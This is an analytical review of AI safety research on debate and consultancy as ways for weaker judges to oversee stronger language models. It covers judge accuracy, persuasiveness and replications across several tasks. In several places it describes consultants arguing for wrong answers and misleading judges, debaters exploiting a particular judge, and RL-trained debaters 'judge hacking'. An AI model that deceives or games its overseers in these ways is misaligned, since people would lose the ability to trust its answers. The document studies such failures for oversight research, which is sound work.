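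Stronger debaters may make judges more accurate because the opponent gets better at exposing weak arguments as its own drafts improve. The evidence is mixed. The preference model gave the incorrect side lower scores in later rounds, as one would expect if rebuttals were working. But model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds, and allowing up to six didn't help. Neither debater has seen the other's argument in the first round, so a judge who does well at that point can't be relying on rebuttals. Model judges may only need to see the best quotations from both sides next to each other.

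### How general the claim is

The paper's title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, does not specify a task. One reader, who had not yet read the paper, objected to this in an online discussion. He suggested changing "leads" to "led", because people working on AI governance might otherwise think the experiments had established a general law about persuasion. Another commenter replied that titles have to be short and that getting the abstract right matters more.

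A reader on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, liked the paper but thought its abstract overstated the results, since debates about a hidden story are a narrow case. Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, agreed that the domain was narrow and promised to add caveats. In the version published in the conference proceedings, Khan and colleagues still write that debate "consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions", without naming the dataset. Valentine also said that they had tested their main result, the rise of accuracy with debater Elo, only on QuALITY, and that he would like someone to try to replicate it elsewhere.

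The critics were right that QuALITY suits debate unusually well. Khan and colleagues turned to it after debate failed on other tasks. They had first tried debates in which GPT-4 was both debater and judge and neither role had extra information. On nine of ten standard benchmarks, the judge did worse after a debate than a single model did using the best of several simpler methods, such as step-by-step reasoning. Debate did better only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. In another trial, Claude 2 judged debates between GPT-4 debaters and did no better than when it answered alone.

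Valentine's explanation is that a transcript mostly adds noise when the judge could already answer well, and that when the judge can't, debaters built on the same model don't know enough to argue well either. He doesn't consider these failures strong evidence, because the team spent only a few weeks on the trials and trained no models. The trials also differ from the headline result in that they tested whether debate helps a judge at all. Accuracy could rise with debater strength even where debate doesn't help. Valentine would think less of debate if GPT-5 turned out to be much better than GPT-4 at some task, but a GPT-4 judge who saw everything the debaters saw still gained nothing from debates between GPT-5 debaters.

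In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers behind the earlier study with human debaters praised the graph of judge accuracy against debater strength as exactly what work on scalable oversight should aim for, but noted that the human-debater result came from a single domain. Later tests on other tasks have had mixed results. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, repeated the comparison on short stories with very little computing power and again found that debate could help. These debaters weren't optimised for persuasiveness, so the replication supports the benefit of debate but doesn't test how judge accuracy changes with debater strength.

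Another objection is that part of the correct-answer advantage may come from the tendency of RLHF-trained models to avoid defending false answers. The advantage might be smaller with models that lack this tendency. Khan and colleagues didn't test models that were willing to deceive, which are the ones people would most need to oversee, and they say it is unclear whether debate would work with them.

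Debaters might also learn to exploit the judge. Best-of-N only chooses among arguments that a model would have written anyway, so it is unlikely to find a trick that works on a particular judge. Valentine and his co-authors had GPT-4 judge debates between people that Michael and colleagues had recorded, and it was more accurate after debates than after consultancies. But those debaters were writing for a human judge. People who knew that their judge was a language model would probably try strange adversarial strategies, and Valentine wouldn't be surprised if these worked so well that more persuasive debaters no longer made the judge more accurate. He wouldn't consider that strong evidence against debate, because current language models are far more vulnerable to such attacks than people are.

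## Why stronger consultants lower judge accuracy

Khan and colleagues also used best-of-N and critique-and-refinement to make consultants more persuasive. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, accuracy fell as the number of drafts rose. Selecting among drafts helped consultants defending the incorrect answer more than those defending the correct one, and the judge wasn't told which kind of consultant it had.

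On the 47 questions given to both model and human judges, model judges were 54% accurate after questioning a GPT-4-Turbo consultant with best-of-16. This was only slightly above their 48% accuracy with just the question and the two answers, and far below their 76% in debates. Human judges reached 78%, ten points below their accuracy in debates. The difference between debate and consultancy was statistically significant both when people questioned the models themselves (p = 0.048) and when they only read finished transcripts (p = 0.001). The consultancy transcripts included questions from GPT-4-Turbo.

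Part of the fall in accuracy follows from how persuasiveness and accuracy are defined in consultancy. This part is easy to confuse with the rest, which depends on how models and judges behave.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Let c be the chance that the judge accepts the answer of a correct consultant, and i the chance that it accepts the answer of an incorrect one. With both assignments equally common, the consultant's win rate is

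W = (c + i)/2

In these symbols, the earlier formula for judge accuracy is

accuracy = 1/2 + (c − i)/2

By this formula, the human judges' 78% accuracy means they accepted correct consultants 56 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. For model judges, the difference was 8 points.

Since i = 2W − c, the second equation can also be written as accuracy = 1/2 + c − W. The chance c can't exceed 1, and therefore

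accuracy ≤ 1.5 − W

This ceiling only matters when W is above 50%, because below that it exceeds 100%. The judge can be at most 80% accurate when the consultant wins 70% of the time, and at most 60% accurate when the consultant wins 90% of the time. If the consultant always wins, the judge accepts every answer it hears and is right half the time, however good its judgement would otherwise be.

Here are two invented consultants:

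| Consultant | c | i | Win rate W | Ceiling | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 85% | 45% | 65% | 85% | 70% |
| Stronger | 92% | 78% | 85% | 65% | 57% |

Replacing the weaker consultant with the stronger one lowered judge accuracy by 13 points, from 70% to 57%. At least 5 of those points were unavoidable, because the stronger consultant won 85% of the time, and a judge can be at most 65% accurate with a consultant that wins that often. The other 8 points depended on how the stronger consultant's wins were split between correct and incorrect answers. If it had won every time it was correct and 70% of the time when it was incorrect, its win rate would still have been 85%, but the judge would have been 65% accurate.

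### Why debate has no such ceiling

In self-play debate, one copy of the debater wins whenever the other loses, so the debater's overall win rate is always 50%, regardless of the judge's accuracy. Making both copies more persuasive therefore doesn't limit accuracy.

The same ceiling applies when a strong debater faces a much weaker one. Suppose the stronger debater wins 92% of its debates when arguing for the correct answer and 78% when arguing for the incorrect one. The judge's accuracy over both assignments is then 57%, as with the stronger consultant in the table. Self-play avoids this because the opponent improves at the same rate. In consultancy, only the judge can counter the consultant, and Khan and colleagues kept the judge fixed while the consultants improved.

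Their main debate plot therefore has Elo ratings from the tournament on its horizontal axis, while the consultancy plot has W. They also published the two results side by side with win rate on both horizontal axes, but the debaters' win rate was measured against Claude 2.1 writing a single draft. The upward slope for debate therefore relates win rates from one set of matches to judge accuracy in another. In consultancy, c and i determine both the win rate and the accuracy, so the downward slope partly follows from how the two are calculated.

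The line they fitted to the consultancy results also includes a point they didn't measure, at a win rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. Any consultant with that win rate would have to produce that accuracy, so the point is correct but is no evidence about how real consultants behave. It also pulls the right-hand end of the line towards 50%.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

The definitions don't require accuracy to fall while it is still below the ceiling. If c and i both rise by ten points, the win rate rises by ten points and accuracy stays the same. In their advice on writing prompts, Khan and colleagues warn that a stronger prompt may leave average accuracy unchanged, which is one reason they chose consultant prompts by win rate.

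The judge believes consultants arguing for the incorrect answer at rate i and those arguing for the correct answer at rate c. Across a set of consultants, judge accuracy and consultant win rate are negatively correlated exactly when i varies more than c, and positively correlated when c varies more. Experiments found a negative correlation, so making consultants more persuasive mostly changed how often the judge believed the incorrect ones.

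Khan and colleagues attribute the drop in judge accuracy to how the models were trained. RLHF has already made models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, so optimisation has more room to improve their defence of incorrect answers. It also lets a consultant try deceptive approaches. In debate, they found that drafts arguing for incorrect answers varied widely, which fits this explanation.

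A simpler explanation is that c starts closer to 100%, so it has less room to rise than i. Suppose selection raises a consultant's Elo rating against the judge by 200 points on both sides. For the weaker consultant in the table, c would rise from 85% to 95% and i from 45% to 72%. Accuracy would fall from 70% to 61%, although the consultant had gained no special skill at deception. In a self-play debate, the same gain on both sides would leave accuracy unchanged. Comparing the odds of acceptance instead of the win rates would show how much of the decline is left for deception to explain.

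Fewer concessions may explain another part of the drop in accuracy. Consultants concede as well as debaters, and a draft that concedes would presumably score badly with the preference model, so best-of-N should remove many concessions. The judge would then lose accuracy because consultants would give away the answer less often, even if the remaining arguments were no more deceptive than before. Khan and colleagues report that minor edits to the critique-and-refinement prompts sometimes caused concessions on a further 2–3% of all questions.

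Unlike strengthening the consultant, giving the judge more rounds of questioning raised accuracy. When Khan and colleagues extended consultancy to as many as six rounds, both correct and incorrect consultants won less often. The incorrect consultants' win rate must have fallen more, because accuracy rose. Khan and colleagues suspect that a model judge defers less to the consultant as the questioning goes on. A stronger consultant therefore need not lower judge accuracy if the questioning improves too, though they tested this with only one consultant, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16.

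### Why questioning often fails

Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues read these transcripts and found that in 74% of the mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The judge had agreed with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence in only 14%. Most of the misled judges had therefore seen plausible evidence but not the passage that would have refuted it.

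The judges asked consultants for passages that counted against their own answers. But a consultant who produces none may be hiding them, or may be right and have none. In the Captain Varga example, a consultant for either answer could say that there were no such passages.

Human judges' accuracy varied widely from person to person when the consultant was incorrect, but about as little as in debates when the consultant was correct. People were not significantly more or less accurate when they asked the questions themselves than when they read a conversation in which GPT-4-Turbo had asked them.

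When people judged consultancies with two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the difference between their accuracy with correct and with incorrect consultants was smaller than with GPT-4-Turbo. That difference equals c − (1 − i), or 2W − 1, so it measures how often the consultants won. The smaller difference confirms that GPT-4-Turbo was more persuasive to people, but it doesn't by itself mean that the judges were more accurate overall with the weaker models. The steady decline with more drafts comes from experiments with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

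### People and GPT-4 as consultants

Michael and colleagues suggested in 2023 that debate and consultancy respond differently to stronger experts. They compared GPT-4 with skilled people, mostly from New York University's debate team, and used human judges throughout.

| Expert | Judge accuracy in debate (sessions) | Judge accuracy in consultancy (sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% (87) | 80% (76) |
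| People | 84% (154) | 74% (96) |

Replacing GPT-4 with people as the experts raised judge accuracy by 6 points in debate and lowered it by 6 points in consultancy. Michael and colleagues treat this as evidence that more skilled experts make debate work better and consultancy work worse.

The statistical support for that reading is weak. Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between either GPT-4 condition and either human one. If all sessions are independent, the combined 12-point change has a standard error of about 8 points, so chance could easily have produced it. They did find debate significantly better than consultancy when the experts were people (p = 0.04), though only just after allowing for differences between judges (p = 0.0487), but that test compares two protocols at one level of skill.

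The conditions also started at different times. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023, but didn't develop the consultancy baseline until June or add GPT-4 until July. By then, the judges were most experienced with human debates, and some participants had changed.

Human consultants defending an incorrect answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the correct answer (74%) than when it defended the incorrect one (87%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges learn a lot from a badly executed lie, but may still doubt an honest consultant when they catch no lie.

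If human consultants defended correct and incorrect answers equally often, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges accepted about 88% of the correct ones. The consultants' win rate was then about 64%, compared with 44% for GPT-4. Judges can be up to 86% accurate when consultants win 64% of the time, so they could still have matched the 80% they reached with GPT-4. Their accuracy was lower because people were so much better than GPT-4 at defending incorrect answers. The odds that a judge accepted a correct answer were about 2.6 times as high with human consultants as with GPT-4, and the odds that a judge accepted an incorrect one were about 4.5 times as high. These ratios are rough because each percentage comes from only about 40 to 50 sessions, but they suggest that people's advantage over GPT-4 was larger for incorrect answers than for correct ones.

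Part of the difference may come from willingness to deceive rather than skill. Michael and colleagues note that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it a poor liar. The human consultants had no such training, and they used feedback sessions to discuss how to mislead a judge. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer could flatly deny that the story contained contrary evidence, or appear cooperative when the judge became suspicious. Judges learned to ask for longer versions of particular quotations, or for passages from parts of the story that the consultant had avoided.

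52% of the wrong judgements with human consultants involved a failure to extract key evidence. Consultancies also took longer, averaging 4.0 rounds against 2.7 for human debates. Michael and colleagues scored judges on the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. On average, judges would have scored better by declaring both answers equally likely at the start than by questioning a human consultant.

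### When the consultant chooses its side

All of these results assume that the consultant is wrong half the time. When it is right more often, as assistants usually are in ordinary use, the relationship between persuasiveness and accuracy changes. If the consultant is right on a share p of questions,

accuracy = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − i)

A judge who accepts everything now scores p instead of 50%. The table applies this formula to the two invented consultants described earlier. One value of p is the even split, and the others are the shares of questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 answered correctly in the three types of task Kenton and colleagues used.

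| Consultant's own accuracy p | Judge accuracy, weaker consultant | Judge accuracy, stronger consultant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (even split) | 70% | 57% |
| 71% (questions with images) | 76% | 72% |
| 84% (closed tasks) | 80% | 81% |
| 88% (tasks with an article) | 81% | 84% |

With these numbers, the more persuasive consultant lowers the judge's accuracy if it is right on fewer than about 83% of questions, and raises it above that. The rows differ in how often the consultant is right, not in its arguments. In every row, the more persuasive consultant lowers the judge's accuracy from 55% to 22% on the questions the consultant gets wrong. The judge's average accuracy can therefore rise even though the judge catches far fewer mistakes. In the last row, the judge would do better still, at 88%, by accepting every answer without reading the arguments.

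In Kenton and colleagues' open consultancy, language-model judges scored well when the consultant's own answer was correct, but they mostly followed the consultant when its answer was wrong too. The study simulated letting the consultant pick a side by keeping only the existing ordinary consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training on a weak judge's verdicts in consultancy could amplify the consultant's existing errors.

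Judges did worse with these mistaken consultants than with consultants assigned an incorrect answer at random. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average for the judge too. If so, the table overstates judge accuracy on wrong answers, because it uses the same i for every value of p. A model may also argue better for a wrong answer it believes, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

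They also examined open debate, in which one debater defends the model's own answer and the other has to oppose it. Judges sided with the model's answer less often than in open consultancy. They rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected right answers somewhat more often. On tasks with an article, where the model was right 88% of the time, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy because the additional right answers they accepted outnumbered the additional wrong ones. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, while weaker judges did better in open consultancy.

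When the consultant argues for its own answer, judges are therefore no more accurate on average with debate than with consultancy. The case for adding an opponent depends on the questions the stronger model gets wrong, which are a minority in these tasks but matter most for oversight. Kenton and colleagues used only Gemini Pro 1.5 as the consultant, so they didn't test whether a more persuasive consultant would raise or lower judge accuracy under these conditions.

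## Whether the debate result holds on other tasks

Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose with debater strength on questions about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Testing whether this holds on another task requires varying the debaters' strength and measuring judge accuracy at each level. Comparing debate with consultancy at a single strength isn't enough, because judges could be more accurate with debate than with consultancy even if stronger debaters made no difference.

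### Five debaters on eight sets of questions

Kenton and colleagues covered the widest range of tasks. They used five debaters. Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 each wrote a single draft, and the fifth debater was Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four drafts. Debates consisted only of opening arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 sampled pairings, with an equal number from each dataset. Of these models, only Gemini Pro 1.5 can process images, so the debates presumably came from the study's eight text datasets, 64 from each.

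In three of these datasets, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot see: QuALITY, BoolQ (true-or-false questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA (very hard science questions) in which the text is an expert's explanation of the correct answer. The other five are closed tasks: GPQA without the explanation, MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (grade-school math problems), PrOntoQA (synthetic logic puzzles) and TruthfulQA.

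On the tasks with an article, stronger models had higher ratings and the judge was more accurate when they debated. The correct-answer advantage seemed to grow slightly with the rating. On closed tasks, the advantage showed no clear trend, and ratings and judge accuracy varied less between debaters. Kenton and colleagues call the overall effect of debater strength relatively weak and conclude that Khan and colleagues' finding may not generalise well beyond QuALITY.

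The ratings for tasks with an article pool all three datasets, so the trend doesn't show that accuracy rises on each one. A rise is most doubtful on BoolQ. Kenton and colleagues think language models already know many of the facts its questions cover, and Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found mostly flat curves on BoolQ in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

### Persuasiveness or general ability

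As in Khan and colleagues' tournament, most of the variation in strength came from using different models, so general ability could explain the trend as well as persuasiveness could. Kenton and colleagues made one comparison within a single model, testing Gemini Pro 1.5 with one draft and with the best of four. Using the best of four raised the model's rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. They also compared the two settings in the longer debates of their main experiment and again found no consistent benefit.

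Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign, because best-of-N is meant to stand in for training debaters to win. It also conflicts with Khan and colleagues' results, where accuracy rose with the debaters' win rate even among best-of-N versions of just two models. But Khan and colleagues used up to 32 drafts and usually had the judge's own model score them, whereas Kenton and colleagues had the debater model read four drafts together and pick the most persuasive. Four drafts may be too few to raise accuracy by a detectable amount.

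A later experiment varied persuasiveness over a wider range without changing the model. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) searched for better debating prompts, starting with 35 short ones that each described a strategy. These prompts belonged to seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One told the debater to use logical deduction, and another told it that it was its opponent's thesis director.

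1. The prompts debated each other on QuALITY questions, and the experimenters calculated their Elo ratings.
2. They discarded the lower-rated half of each family.
3. A language model wrote new prompts based on the survivors.
4. They repeated this for 20 generations.

In a family called inept persuasion, they did the opposite and discarded the better half, to keep some poor debaters for comparison.

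With a model of 7 billion parameters, the correlation between a prompt's rating and judge accuracy on new questions was 0.89. Every debater was the same model, so the correlation can't be explained by stronger models reading better. But the test used only ten questions, and the range of ratings included the deliberately inept prompts. In another run, the average rating of the inept prompts stayed below 300, while that of the rationality prompts passed 750. Much of the correlation could therefore come from incoherent debaters, who give the judge little useful information, and it may be weaker among competent ones. The wrong answer was also the next option on the list, which is often easier to refute than the most tempting one.

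Reedi and colleagues also evolved prompts directly for judge accuracy, using the answer key. On new questions, the prompts evolved for persuasion often led to equal or higher judge accuracy. This supports the original finding on QuALITY, but they tested no other dataset.

### Why closed tasks might differ

Kenton and colleagues suggest that debaters matter more when the judge can't see the article, because the judge then depends on them for information. On a closed task, the judge can work out an answer itself and ignore the debate.

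This explanation also accounts for the narrow range of ratings. Suppose a strong debater beats a weak one on 80% of the questions where the judge relies on the arguments. If the judge relied on them for every question, the strong debater would lead by about 300 points on Kenton and colleagues' scale. But if the judge answers three quarters of the questions without relying on the arguments, each debater wins half of those, because they swap sides and each argues for the judge's answer half the time. The strong debater's overall win rate then falls to 57.5%, and its lead shrinks to about 66 points.

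The gain in accuracy shrinks too. If replacing the weak debater with the strong one raises accuracy by 20 points on questions where the judge relies on the arguments, it raises accuracy by only five points across all the questions. But the slope is roughly seven points of accuracy per 100 rating points in both cases. Kenton and colleagues' explanation therefore predicts smaller differences in rating and accuracy than on the article tasks, but not necessarily a flatter slope.

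A trend in judge accuracy is hard to detect over a narrow range of debater strength. About 320 of the 512 debates would have been on closed tasks, and with two debaters in each, every debater would have taken part in about 128. An accuracy of 80% measured on 128 debates has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a real five-point difference between two debaters could easily go unnoticed.

A judge that ignores the debaters also creates a correct-answer advantage. If the judge answers 80% of questions correctly by itself, every debater will seem to have an advantage of about 300 points on this scale, however badly the debater argues. This may be why Kenton and colleagues found it especially easy to argue for the truth on closed tasks.

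A bigger problem with using these results as evidence about weak judges is that the main judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, was at least as capable as all five debaters. On closed tasks, it therefore had neither less information nor less ability than they did. Kenton and colleagues say of their main experiment that this judge isn't very informative about scalable oversight on closed tasks when it is the same model as the debaters. They repeated the ratings with the weaker Gemini Pro 1.0 as judge and got somewhat similar results, but reported these only for all tasks together. Their little evidence of a flat line on closed tasks therefore comes from Gemini Pro 1.5, which didn't need the debaters' help.

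Their study of judging mistakes gives a better reason to expect less from stronger debaters. They read 24 debates on closed tasks in which Gemini Pro 1.5 had picked the wrong answer, 12 on logic puzzles and 12 on TruthfulQA. On the logic puzzles, 11 of the 12 mistakes came from the judge's faulty reasoning, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. On TruthfulQA, six of the 12 came from ambiguous questions. Poor debating by the correct side explained only three of the 24 mistakes. In Khan and colleagues' debates about hidden stories, by contrast, most of the human judges' mistakes involved quotations that the correct debater had chosen badly. A stronger debater can choose better quotations, but may not be able to help a judge who has read the decisive objection and not followed it.

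### Grade-school mathematics with weaker judges

In *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*, Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024) tested judges weaker than many of the debaters. They took problems from GSM8K and generated 100 wrong answers with false proofs, so each question had a correct and an incorrect option. The seven debaters ranged from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the four judges were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The researchers had every debater face every other one in single-turn debates and calculated Elo ratings in the same way as Kenton and colleagues.

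More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. This is stronger evidence than the results on Kenton and colleagues' closed tasks, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far better at mathematics than Llama 2 7B, so Llama could have benefited from its help.

The ratings may partly explain the result, because judges may have favored debaters from their own model family. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and the Llama 2 7B judge with the Llama 2 13B debater. Both GPT judges ranked the Llama 2 7B debater last, but neither Llama judge did. Such a bias would make a real link between argument quality and judge accuracy harder to detect.

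Single-turn debates also give a debater no chance to point out the faulty step in its opponent's proof. This probably matters less than one would expect, since judge accuracy didn't change significantly on closed tasks or any others when Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three turns to one.

### Coding and visual puzzles

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested selection on tasks where debaters choose their own position. In their simplest format, one model proposes a solution, a second model criticises it, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. In another format, two models each propose a solution, and the judge may accept both or reject both.

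The experimenters used two pairs of models. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. The tasks were programming problems from BigCodeBench+ and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. To vary the debater's strength, they kept each solution fixed and had the debater either write one speech or choose the highest-scoring of four.

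On ARC-AGI, choosing among four speeches raised judge accuracy in debate by 0.4 to 7.5 percentage points across both pairs of models and both formats. In consultancy, the change was between −3.0 and +0.4 points. Debate and consultancy differed most for the GPT-5 models with a single proposer, where selection raised accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1% in debate and lowered it from 78.0% to 75.0% in consultancy. In debate, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 14.7 percentage points.

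This resembles the pattern on QuALITY, even though the judge has no hidden text to learn about in this task. But the pattern didn't hold on programming. With a single proposer, selection helped consultancy about two points more than debate for both pairs of models, and with two proposers the difference wasn't significant. Elasky and Nakasako suspect that the programming problems were too easy to leave much room for improvement. Both GPT-5 proposers were correct in 82% of rounds on programming, compared with 44% on ARC-AGI.

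Even on ARC-AGI, the improvement may only have undone harm caused by the speeches, because the judge did as well when it saw the proposed solutions without any speeches as it did in the best debate or consultancy format. Accuracy can therefore rise with debater strength even if the judge gains nothing from hearing the debate. The test also included only two levels of strength, and better speeches can't correct a wrong solution.

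A follow-up, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), gives a more precise idea of when a stronger debater should help. It tested five pairs of a debater and a weaker judge on competitive programming and on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. The judge changed along with the debater, so the results don't isolate the effect of debater strength. Debate beat consultancy for three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. In those pairs, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and debate made no difference.

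Judges can therefore benefit from debate even when they see everything, provided the critic knows something they don't. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's. If that also held when the same judge was paired with increasingly able critics, the judge's accuracy would rise almost as much as the critics' own ability to spot mistakes. Persuasiveness would then matter only as a sign of that ability. Nobody has run this test, and Elasky and colleagues describe their condition as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

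The judge also has to check the criticism. In one unsuccessful pair, gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B as the judge, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct consultancy verdicts that the experimenters reviewed. In debates this fell to 16–31%, because the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. The critic in this pair was also no better than the judge, so the result doesn't show how much the lack of checking mattered by itself.

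### Image recognition with agents of adjustable strength

A 2026 experiment varied the agents' strength from random play to perfect play. It used a game from Irving and colleagues' original proposal, in which a judge must recognise an image from a few small pieces that agents choose to reveal. The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells. The judge was a small neural network, trained to identify images from four randomly chosen cells and then left unchanged.

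In consultancy, one agent looks at the whole image, commits to a class (such as the digit 7), and chooses all four cells. In debate, the first agent commits to a class and the two agents choose two cells each. The first tries to raise the judge's confidence in that class and the second tries to lower it. The first agent commits to whichever class it expects to score best with the judge, so it gives the correct answer only when the correct class is the easiest to argue for.

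The agents are search programs that can calculate the best move against this judge. The experimenters weakened them with quantilization, in which an agent ranks its options and picks at random from the top part of the list. An agent is at full strength when that part contains only the best option, and it chooses cells at random when that part is the whole list.

The main measure was how often the first agent committed to the correct class. The experimenters used three sets of images (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs), each in its original form and in a version without the simplest statistical differences between classes. As the consultant went from random to full strength, its answer became less accurate on all six versions, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. Accuracy changed much less in debate, where it was between 4.0 points lower and 1.8 points higher with both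 agents at full strength than with random choices.

Debate thus kept stronger agents from misleading the judge, but their strength did little to improve the judge's accuracy. Accuracy could have risen, since it stayed far below that of a network that saw the whole image. The experimenters' explanation is that a strong consultant finds rare combinations of cells that fool the judge, and an opponent who controls two of the four cells prevents this. Preventing it wouldn't by itself give the judge better evidence for the truth.

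The pattern was different when the judge made its own guess from the revealed cells, without seeing which class the agent had committed to. In consultancy, as the agent got stronger, these guesses became more accurate and then less accurate on five of the six sets. A moderately strong consultant chose more informative cells than random selection would, but a very strong one exploited the judge's weaknesses.

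These weaknesses depended on the judge's training, which had not included cells picked to persuade it. When the experimenters trained judges on cells the agents chose, consultancy did about as well as debate. They didn't vary the agents' strength with those judges, so it isn't clear whether a stronger consultant would still have done harm. The game also has no verbal arguments. Even random cells are useful evidence about an image, while random lines from a story would rarely answer a question about it.

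The table compares these results with Khan and colleagues' original finding.

| Experiment | Task | What the judge lacks | Range of debater strength | Accuracy with stronger debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Science-fiction stories (QuALITY) | Information | 20 debaters built from four models | Rises |
| Reedi and colleagues | QuALITY | Information | Evolved prompts for one model, including inept ones | Rises, but measured on ten questions |
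| Kenton and colleagues | Three tasks with a hidden article | Information | Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 | Rises modestly |
| Kenton and colleagues | Five closed tasks | Nothing, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge | The same five debaters, with closer ratings | Little trend |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Grade-school mathematics | Reasoning ability, for the weaker judges | Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No rise |
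| Elasky and Nakasako | ARC-AGI puzzles | Reasoning ability | One speech or the best of four | Rises |
| Elasky and Nakasako | Programming | Reasoning ability | One speech or the best of four | No more gain than in consultancy |
| Image experiment (2026) | Images seen through four cells | Information | Random to perfect choice of cells | Roughly flat, for the first agent's answer |

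## Debaters trained to win

The language models in the experiments described so far did not learn from winning or losing debates. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, in which each verdict makes a model more likely to use the kind of argument that won. Their theoretical claim is about optimal play, in which each debater uses the strategy that does best against the strongest possible opponent. Models that have never been trained to debate may be far from optimal play.

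The simplest version of the game has a proposer, which gives an answer a, and a critic, which attacks it with a criticism c. Let J(a, c) be the probability that the judge accepts the answer after hearing both. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the ideal proposer looks for the answer that survives the strongest criticism, which is the answer with the highest value of

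min over c of J(a, c)

Suppose that, without criticism, a judge would accept a persuasive wrong answer 90% of the time and a plain correct one 70% of the time. The best possible criticism lowers these rates to 30% and 60%. A proposer trained without a critic learns to give the wrong answer, while one trained against a perfect critic learns to give the correct one. But if a mediocre critic lowers the wrong answer's rate only to 75%, the proposer still wins more often by giving the wrong answer.

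Choosing among drafts can't show how such a game would develop. Reinforcement learning (RL) repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever earned a high reward. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* that this can gradually lead to behaviour the original model would almost never have produced. That could include better arguments or tricks that work on one particular judge.

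### Early training on hidden stories

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used two-option QuALITY questions to train debaters based on Claude 2. Each debater wrote one statement without seeing its opponent's. The argument for the answer the judge preferred received a reward equal to the judge's margin of preference, and the other argument received a penalty of the same size. Meanwhile, the judge learned from the correct answers to 1,586 training questions.

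The debaters' Elo ratings rose during training, and best-of-N selection raised them further. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, while a judge that never saw the arguments stayed at about 67%. But these figures combine results from debaters of all strengths, so they show the judge improving with practice. When Radhakrishnan plotted accuracy against debater rating, he found no strong trend, even for the most trained judge. He thought the models' limited abilities were a more likely cause than a flaw in debate.

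A clearer result came a year later from Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, which first learned the format from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. It then practised against itself on 1,252 QuALITY questions:

1. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side.
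2. The debate continued separately from each speech to the end.
3. The judge's final confidence in that side became the score of the speech that led there.
4. Training made the higher-scoring speech more likely, using a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs.

Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge, then left it unchanged. They fine-tuned it partly because the ordinary GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time before the consultants were trained to persuade.

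The debater's expected win rate against other versions of itself saved during training rose from 31% to 67%. On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the one trained only on transcripts (p < 10⁻⁶). The training never rewarded the debater for making the judge accurate, so this result supports the upward trend in judge accuracy that Khan and colleagues had found when they strengthened debaters by selecting drafts.

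Judge accuracy rose only slightly for such a large gain in debater strength. In direct matches, the trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, a lead of about 270 Elo points. Accuracy averaged 77% over training. If it rose from roughly 75% to 79%, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew by only about 40 points, so most of what the debater learned must have helped it about equally whether it was right or wrong.

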